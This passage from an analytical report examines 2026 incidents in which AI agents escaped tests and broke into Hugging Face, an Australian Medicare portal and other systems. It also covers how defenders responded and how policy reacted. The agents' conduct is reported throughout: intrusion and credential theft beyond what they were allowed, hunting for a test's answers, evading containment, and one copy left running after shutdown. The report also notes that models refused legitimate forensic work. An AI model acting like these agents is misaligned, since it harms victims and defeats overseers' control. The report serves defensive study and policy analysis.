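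| Analyse | Work out what the system did and what it can still reach | Tested AI tools for reading logs, and staff who can use them |
| Contain | Cut off the system's access | A realistic idea of how quickly it will try another route |
| Recover | Replace stolen passwords and damaged machines | Little, because this depends mainly on backups and practice |
| Warn others | Tell the developer and other possible victims | Knowledge of which details other defenders need |

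Experience with similar AI mostly saves defenders time, and how much that helps depends on how fast the escaped system spreads. As an invented example, suppose the system controls 10 computers and doubles that number every 12 hours. If defenders take four days to stop it, it will control 2,560. If experience cuts their response to 30 hours, it will control about 57. But if the number doubles every hour, the system will run out of computers to infect well before the 30 hours are up, so the faster response will achieve very little.

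### How Hugging Face defended itself

The best-documented case so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

Hugging Face already used a language model to sort security alerts, and this helped it notice the intrusion from a combination of weak signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the company says its staff had to connect thousands of such signals while the agents kept trying new routes. The route that worked was "hidden inside the noise" of the failures.

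Detection was still too slow to prevent serious damage. The agents spent a weekend moving between Hugging Face's internal systems and collecting passwords and access keys. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that it first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from a criminal preparing one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, so they didn't have to send stolen passwords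 to another company. With its help, they worked out the order of events, listed the stolen credentials, and separated real damage from false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

To contain the attack, Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their access and replaced the affected credentials. Recovery took more work because the agents had scattered code from their hacking test across the company's systems, and this code looked very much like rootkits, programs that help an intruder keep hidden control of a computer. Staff rebuilt any system they had doubts about from a clean copy, which came to about a third of the company's infrastructure (Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*).

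Hugging Face published a warning on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and also informed the police. On a call a week later, nearly 700 security chiefs heard what Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the industry association that organised the call.

### Reconciling the dates and counts

Accounts of the attack disagree about when it started, how long it lasted and what the agents took. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Hugging Face's own timeline together give this sequence:

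| Date in July 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Agents prepare the attack from outside | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 | Agents are inside the company's systems | Staff do not know about the attack |
| 16 | The company publishes its first account | |
| 17 | | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | | An alert reveals other suspicious activity by its agents |
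| 20 | The company recognises details from OpenAI's investigation | Staff link their agents to the attack |
| 21 | | OpenAI tells the public |

The actions Hugging Face could recover ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about four and a half days, according to the company's summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). When the first one took place, it was still 8 July in California, which may be why OpenAI gives that date.

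The agents spent the first two days working outside Hugging Face's systems. They were then inside them for "roughly two and a half days", says Hugging Face in a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Reports of a four-day attack therefore include the preparation, while reports that it began on 11 July count from the break-in.

Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 events, then about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups in a later timeline. The company counted only the actions it could recover, so the true total may be higher. According to Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*, 4,914 of the recovered actions came before the agents had touched Hugging Face. That leaves at most about 12,700 recovered actions that its defences could have noticed. Most of the 17,600 actions failed.

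An early study by the Cloud Security Alliance counted three partial datasets among the material the agents read, but Hugging Face's timeline lists five. The higher figure is probably more accurate because it comes from Hugging Face's own reconstruction. OpenAI later added that its agents had downloaded four private code repositories. If that code belonged to Hugging Face, this is consistent with the company's statement that the five datasets were the only customer content involved.

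### What the defence does and doesn't prove

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without having seen the model behind it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the attack. But Hugging Face was familiar with similar AI and had built tools with language models before it needed them. This supports the claim that familiarity helps, at least with detection and analysis.

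The defenders also managed with GLM-5.2, a weaker model than the attackers had. It came out in mid-June and was several months behind the best closed models at hacking. But understanding an attack afterwards is easier than inventing one, and Hugging Face could read the attackers' logs and rebuild any machine it owned. So a model too weak to carry out the attack might still have been able to help investigate it.

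Other victims might not be able to do the same. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Storing them at one byte each takes about 750 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H100 chips. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $300,000. A hospital could rent them for a few days for far less, but unlike Hugging Face, whose business is running AI models, it might not have anyone who knew how to set up the model during an emergency.

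Hugging Face needed a model that would work with dangerous material. Public release alone did not provide one, since the Anthropic models that refused to help were already available to customers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that restrictions on the best models may be making people less safe, because attackers ignore the restrictions while defenders are held back by them. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that defenders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

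His company's first account is more cautious. It says the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and recommends preparing a model that defenders can run themselves. Vetted access to a hosted model might also have solved the problem, by letting Hugging Face analyse the logs without giving criminals the same help. OpenAI and Anthropic already reserve their strongest hacking models for approved defenders, through programmes such as Trusted Access for Cyber and Project Glasswing (SC Media).

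Vetting has to happen before an attack, though, and small organisations may not apply until they are attacked. Using a hosted model also means sending the logs, including any stolen passwords, to the company that runs it. Mari DeGrazia, who teaches digital forensics at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommends using both kinds of model, depending on the job (DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*).

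OpenAI's response is evidence against the familiarity claim. No one outside the company knew these models better, yet OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that agents were scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced this to a hacking test, found that the agents were passing each other messages through a software service, and decided to let the test continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and fixed some of its weaknesses. The company resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

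Knowing that the agents were taking a hacking test may have made their hacking look normal. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how important the messages were. Some people in the company had relevant experience, but it had not reached the people who needed it. Hugging Face had a simpler job in one respect, since nobody was supposed to be hacking its systems.

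The agents were also easier to defend against than a determined attacker would have been. They weren't trying to cause damage, and Hugging Face found that whenever they sent a destructive command to its cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result. They repeated steps that had already worked, sent pointless commands and left behind encryption keys that helped the defenders read hidden material. A system that tried to avoid detection might have left much less for GLM-5.2 to analyse.

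### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Hugging Face had to respond after agents broke in. Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a limited release of Claude Mythos, on 7 April 2026 to remove security flaws before an attacker could use them.

Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. But more than 99% of them still had no patch. Mozilla had tried an early version of the model on Firefox, and two weeks after the launch it released a version of the browser with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos had helped it find.

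Mozilla's experience shows how early access can help a well-staffed team that controls its own software and can update it automatically. The main obstacle, as the 99% figure shows, is that AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything else.

Suppose an AI finds 1,000 flaws in a set of programs whose maintainers can fix 20 a week. If other developers' models can find the same flaws after 30 weeks, 400 will still be unfixed. Fixing the most dangerous flaws first would help, and so would having AI draft the patches, as OpenAI has done for Linux. Giving more people access to the AI would help only if some of them also fixed flaws.

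Early access also can't cover everything. Three months after Glasswing began, OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in Artifactory, a commercial program that many companies use to store software. Neither its maker, JFrog, nor OpenAI had known about them. Glasswing's results so far are good evidence that defenders made some software safer, but the flaws already fixed are a poor guide to how many remain, so the results are only weak evidence that an escaped system would find no way in.

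### WannaCry

After a developer releases a patch, people still have to install it. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the way Windows shares files. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting the flaw, apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. On 12 May, somebody released WannaCry, a worm that used the tool to spread, encrypting files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days.

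Defenders had 59 days to install the patch, and for the last 28 it was public knowledge that a working attack existed. Britain's National Health Service had specifically warned its hospitals in March and April, but many did not treat the warning as urgent, and WannaCry disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. Hospitals may be slow to update computers because they can't easily switch them off, or because medical equipment depends on a particular version of the software.

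Experience with older worms did help to end the attack. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address nobody owned. He registered it, as he often did when studying malicious software, and this turned out to stop most new infections. He was also lucky that the worm's creators had included such an obvious weakness.

Six weeks later, on 27 June, another attack called NotPetya used the same tool and caused billions of dollars of damage. Almost every company had heard of WannaCry by then, but that did not protect everybody. Some computers were still unpatched, and NotPetya could also steal passwords from one computer and use them to enter others that had the patch.

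Letting people try a powerful AI model can warn them without making them safer. A hospital manager who has watched a public model find security flaws still needs money, staff and permission to replace old equipment. Without these, an extra year of public access may change little.

### Adapting to AI that will spread anyway

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for deciding what that manager, or a government, should do. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing whether developers build it or who gets it. Adaptation therefore differs from restraint, which is meant to change one or both.

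They divide the path to harm into five stages. Somebody develops an AI ability, other people gain access to it, and somebody uses it dangerously. That use causes an initial harm, which then leads to wider damage. Society can adapt at each of the last three stages:

- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use harder or more costly.
- **Defence** accepts that the dangerous use will happen and tries to prevent the initial harm.
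- **Remedy** accepts that the initial harm will happen and tries to limit the damage that follows.

OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face users' passwords and access keys on the public internet. Keeping these private would have been avoidance, because the agents would have had fewer credentials to use. Fixing the flaws in Hugging Face's systems beforehand would have been defence. Replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding infrastructure was remedy.

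Bernardi and colleagues also count the threat of punishment as a form of avoidance. This threat could make developers more careful, but it would presumably do little to deter a system that has already escaped. In their example of losing control of AI, institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI because it seems efficient, until people can no longer oversee it. They don't apply the framework to a sudden escape, which would leave much less time for adaptation.

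Adapting well means repeating three tasks: identifying and assessing a risk, choosing a response, and carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to do this its resilience. Before WannaCry, the NHS had managed the first task and part of the second, since it knew about the danger and had chosen to patch its computers, but it failed at the third. Public use of AI helps most with identifying risks, while the other tasks depend more on institutions than on familiarity with AI.

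Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that society should plan around adaptation buffers, the time it has before a dangerous ability spreads. The first developer to reach an ability usually spends a great deal, but others can soon do it for less. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered similar performance for a tenth of that, according to figures Bernardi and colleagues cite. Keeping an ability from everyone forever would require increasingly intrusive controls, so Toner would use the buffer to prepare.

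Secrecy leaves defenders less time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous ability will be widely available seven months after a company first develops it. If the company tells defenders after six weeks, roughly as Anthropic did with Mythos, they have about five and a half months to prepare. If it waits six months, they have one month. If a secret developer tells nobody and its system escapes, defenders may not learn of the ability until that time has run out.

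A public release gives defenders full information about the ability, but it also ends the buffer by making the ability widely available. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company gradually gives more people access, so that defenders have time to act on what they learn. The people who most need to prepare should therefore get access first, whereas a company might prefer to start with its largest customers.

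### Where familiarity helps less

Preparation is much slower in biology than in software. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine a record 11 months later, in December. If a released model helped somebody make a dangerous virus, people who had used the model would have no more immunity than anybody else. Their experience could still help a government choose which DNA orders to screen or which vaccines to start developing, but those projects take years.

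Attackers can learn from released models too. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack. Later that month, it found a new version that targeted companies' trained AI models, according to Forlini. OpenAI expects criminals to copy and improve on the methods its agents used against Hugging Face. An open-weight model that helps a company read its logs can also help a criminal plan a break-in, and neither needs permission to use it. A release that makes society better prepared for an escaped system may also cause more ordinary attacks in the meantime.

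Whether this is a good trade depends on how similar the escaped system is to the released ones. Hugging Face could tell that an AI was attacking it partly because the agents behaved clumsily. The logs contained thousands of lines of incoherent text, and brilliant attacks alternated with useless commands. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists several such signs for other defenders. These signs should help against agents like OpenAI's, but future systems may not make the same mistakes. A defender who has learned to look for nonsense in the logs might even mistake a competent AI attack for a human one.

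The same problem affects decoys. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends planting fake accounts and passwords, because today's agents cannot easily distinguish them from real ones. An agent that tries to use a fake password reveals itself. Each generation of models may be better at recognising such traps, so decoys need regular testing against newer models, which outsiders can do only if developers give them access.

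More basic defences should remain useful for longer. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the agents' speed and independence were new, but they used familiar methods, exploiting exposed passwords and accounts that had more access than necessary. Limiting each account's access and regularly replacing passwords can make an attack by a person or an AI harder, and neither requires experience with the latest model.

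It is hard to say how much experience would help against a system far more capable than any that people have seen. Such a system might find flaws nobody had imagined, persuade staff to help it or avoid triggering any alert. Practice against weaker AI would still have closed some easy routes, but it could also make defenders overconfident if they assumed that stopping one escaped system meant they could stop the next. The argument for familiarity, like OpenAI's case for gradual release, is therefore weakest against a secret developer working several generations ahead of public systems.

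### Plans for an emergency

The attack on Hugging Face has led to more detailed plans for responding to AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance published guidance on 28 July with separate lists for the following week, month and quarter:

- Within a week, companies should list their riskiest agents, block them from making outside connections without approval, and give them an emergency shutdown that works independently.
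- Within a month, they should check that they have an AI model that will analyse malicious code during a real attack, with an open-weight model as a backup, and practise rebuilding systems from clean copies.
- Within a quarter, they should rehearse several emergencies, including one in which their own agent attacks another company and one in which their AI model refuses to help.

Many of these measures directly address problems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Rob T. Lee, who helped write the alliance's study of the attack, adds on the SANS website that every agent should have a named human owner and that someone should be authorized in advance to shut it down. Such a rule might have changed the outcome on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff saw the agents misbehaving and let the test continue. But the alliance wrote the guidance within weeks, and companies have yet to show how well it works in an emergency.

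A shutdown also works only if the developer knows where the system is running. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down what it believed was all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running on its own machines. Reporting deadlines are another weakness, because California gives companies up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, six times as long as the agents spent inside Hugging Face.

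OpenAI could at least stop the agents, because the models controlling them ran on its own computers even while the agents attacked somebody else's. An escaped system that copied its weights to machines around the world would be much harder to stop, because the copies would keep running after its developer switched off the original.

In a 2025 paper for RAND, Michael Vermeer considered three responses to an AI that had spread worldwide. Governments could shut down the internet, disable electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, or release specialised AI programs to hunt the system or compete with it for computers. The first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect, and might still leave some copies running. The third would require building, in advance, AI that could spread across other people's computers without getting out of control. Vermeer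 doubted that the existing options would work well. Defenders therefore have far better chances in the first hours, before the system has copied itself, and experience with similar AI is most useful if it helps them notice the escape that early.

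## Whether visible accidents lead to action

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody noticed for weeks. An accident like this can prompt action only after someone discovers and reports it, so the value of early accidents depends on who finds out and when.

### The Medicare breach

The agent, an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public ones, had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It got the server to run its commands, then read internal files and settings. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

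The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct most of these dates:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach internally | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
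| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 92 |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | More than 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, because it was still 18 June in California.

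*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training incidents after its agents attacked Hugging Face. One visible accident therefore led to the discovery of another that might have stayed hidden. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts.

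OpenAI was only partly responsible for the delay. Its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Officials then rated the incident "low" in impact, and the agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The portal had stayed online for 88 days with a flaw that anyone else could have found.

The Medicare breach came 19 days before OpenAI's agents reached the internet in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had noticed the breach at the time, it would have had a warning that its agents were breaking into other people's computers.

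### Who disclosed the accidents

| Incident | Who told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 days after the intrusion ended; 8 days until OpenAI took responsibility |
| Anthropic's models break into three companies | Anthropic, on 30 July | Up to about three months |
| Medicare breach, June | Albanese | About three months |

Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty tests behind Anthropic's three break-ins went back to April. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the tests connected to the internet.

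The quickest disclosure came from a victim that had noticed the attack on its own. In the other two cases, the public found out only after the developer looked through its own records. In early September, an OpenAI executive told Axios that the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. By 18 September, the company was promising to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

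Disclosures can also leave out important details. On 9 October, Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a US government website, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and avoided a fee for public data on a state website. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed only on 26 October that the state was Georgia and the data was about its voters.

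### What companies and governments did

| Period in 2026 | Companies | Governments and lawmakers | Changes in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 16 July | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a global pause | Trump signs an order on frontier AI; two House members draft a federal bill; Australia sets up an Office of AI | Illinois enacts a frontier safety law on 6 July |
| 16–31 July | Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose incidents | Members of Congress introduce at least three AI safety bills | No federal law |
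| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Australia's parliament appoints an AI committee | No federal law |
| September | OpenAI pauses training again and shelves a model; six companies sign a White House accord | Trump rejects calls for regulation; Republican senators block two safety bills | California enacts two laws on AI auditors |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more incidents | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas both companies; eight states sue OpenAI | No federal law |
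| November to early December | OpenAI admits outside assessors | Australia announces plans for a regulator; members of Congress propose stricter bills | No federal law |

No law required the companies to pause training or sign the accord. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accord, which Trump and the companies' leaders signed on 29 September, commits the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump called it "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, though Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) notes that the government could later write its measures into law.

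On 14 September, Trump dismissed industry leaders' calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In October he created a Super Intelligence Force, which is due to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Three federal agencies also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, such as keeping monitoring systems where AI agents cannot reach them.

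Governments abroad also took steps short of passing laws. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that 20 governments and the European Union adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September.

The California laws are binding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, setting up state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. But rules for auditors do not by themselves force a developer to submit to an audit. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, so the summer's accidents did not inspire them, though the accidents may have made the bills easier to sign.

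The FTC is using existing powers to seek documents about the recent incidents and the companies' safeguards, along with testimony from executives. The companies cannot simply decline, but the inquiry concerns possible violations of existing consumer protection law and creates no new safety rules. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened the inquiry in the summer, and Axios has reported that this was before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the eight states suing OpenAI also rely on consumer protection law.

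### Did the accidents cause the response?

Several of these measures were under way before anyone outside the companies knew about the accidents. The FRONTIER Act, which would require outside review of frontier developers, grew out of a 269-page draft that its sponsors released on 4 June, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill itself reached the House later, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack.

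The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, is more clearly connected to OpenAI's incident, which its sponsors cited. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the bill would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would fine them up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency shutdown order. It has not become law.

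Alarm in Congress rose most sharply in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that companies were building systems they could not control. *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a broader reaction than earlier warnings from AI company staff had received. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times) quotes a policy adviser who said most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. Coxon's warning seems to have moved lawmakers more than the attack had seven weeks earlier. But the attack may have made him easier to believe, and nobody can separate the two effects.

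Australia provides better evidence that an accident can change policy. In December 2025, its government had abandoned plans for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Albanese changed course on 15 July 2026, announcing national AI standards and an office to coordinate them, Computer Weekly reports. The parliamentary committee that later questioned OpenAI was set up on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government did not yet know about the Medicare breach on 15 July or 20 August.

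After the breach, the government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents "rapidly". The review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. So the breach probably made an existing plan stricter. Parliament will not receive the standards until 2027, and the police have not opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

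### Public opinion before and after the summer

American voters were already worried about AI before the accidents. In December 2025, 63% were extremely or very worried, up seven points from two years earlier, and 8 in 10 preferred careful development to rapid advancement, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

In a poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In another poll that month, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). None of these polls repeated the December questions, so we can't tell from them how much the summer changed people's minds. Even a clear increase in concern might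 only have continued the earlier trend.

Concern about the accidents is also hard to separate from other grievances. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Some of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about escaped agents.

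The election could still lead to a safety law because Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Trump can veto any bill they pass. Lau and colleagues report that one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors is rewriting it to require more incident reporting, and to require disclosures and audits when AI helps build new models.

### What happened after earlier disasters

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the political effects of hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He studied them as "focusing events", meaning sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He found that they have more effect when organised groups are ready to use them to promote a policy. The Medicare breach does not fit his definition well, because officials knew about it before the public did and rated its impact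 as low.

A disaster can break a political deadlock, as it did with American drug law. A bill to strengthen the law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent that killed more than 100 people. The following year, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, a requirement that still exists in a stronger form.

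Something similar happened with oil spills. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for them, partly because its members disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws, as they now do about AI. Congress settled the oil spill dispute 17 months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and let the states keep their own rules.

New rules do not always last. In 2010 a blowout and explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and caused a vast spill. Regulators took six years to issue their main rule on preventing blowouts, and relaxed parts of it three years later. *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how this can happen. Alarm about a problem leads to enthusiasm for solving it, which fades as people realise what a solution would cost.

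These examples overstate the effect of disasters in general, because people remember the ones that led to famous laws. They also involved deaths or enormous visible damage. Nobody is known to have died in the AI accidents of 2026, and Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor. But bills are ready in Congress, as they were in 1937 and 1989, so a worse accident might produce a law quickly.

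### When accidents make things worse

Accidents can lead companies to keep more of their models internal, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. They can also discourage companies from looking for incidents or disclosing them, because disclosure can bring legal trouble. After disclosing their incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic received subpoenas, and OpenAI also faced lawsuits and calls for its prosecution in Australia.

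Suppose disclosing a breach costs a company 1 unit in legal trouble and lost customers, and outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering the breach if the company stays silent. A company that cares only about its own costs will disclose the breach only if being caught hiding it would cost more than 20 units. Australia's plan to penalise slow reporting would encourage disclosure, but the penalties would need to be large because outsiders seem so unlikely to find breaches like the one at Medicare.

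Repeated minor accidents may also dull concern. By October, news of AI agents breaking into major systems had given way to stories about an unpaid website fee. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and security staff who regularly receive such notices may come to treat them as routine. Lawmakers in Washington have shown little sign of losing concern so far, and their proposals became stricter between July and December. But five months is probably too short to tell whether their concern will last, especially in an election year.

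Voluntary measures could weaken the pressure for a law. According to Lau and colleagues, a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have let a court block a model only if it posed a predictable and immediate danger. The expected harm had to be at least $1 billion, or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The bill would also have replaced some state laws. Critics said it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now, and Anthropic promised to reconsider the thresholds. A government that wants to be seen to act after an accident might pass a law like this one and then do nothing more.

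### Faster warnings, slower laws

The accidents have improved how OpenAI responds to incidents. After finding the Medicare breach, it took at least 29 days to tell Australia. When another of its agents hacked a New South Wales government system around the start of October, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon said the company now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. OpenAI is also spending more than $500,000 a day searching old records for incidents, and every organisation it warns gets a chance to fix a flaw.

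These changes helped people respond to the New South Wales hack but did not prevent it. Governments have moved more slowly. Between Hugging Face's first disclosure and 4 December, 20 weeks passed without a federal law on frontier AI. At the spring's rate of one new top model every seven weeks, that is enough time for nearly three. Early accidents have therefore improved preparation mainly inside the companies that had them, and that preparation depends on those companies remaining willing to pay for it.

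The accidents are also weak evidence for releasing models earlier. Unreleased models carried out most of the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, and the public learned about them because victims, developers and officials disclosed them. A secret developer would be unlikely to warn its victims, so they would have to notice the intrusion themselves, as Hugging Face did and Services Australia did not.
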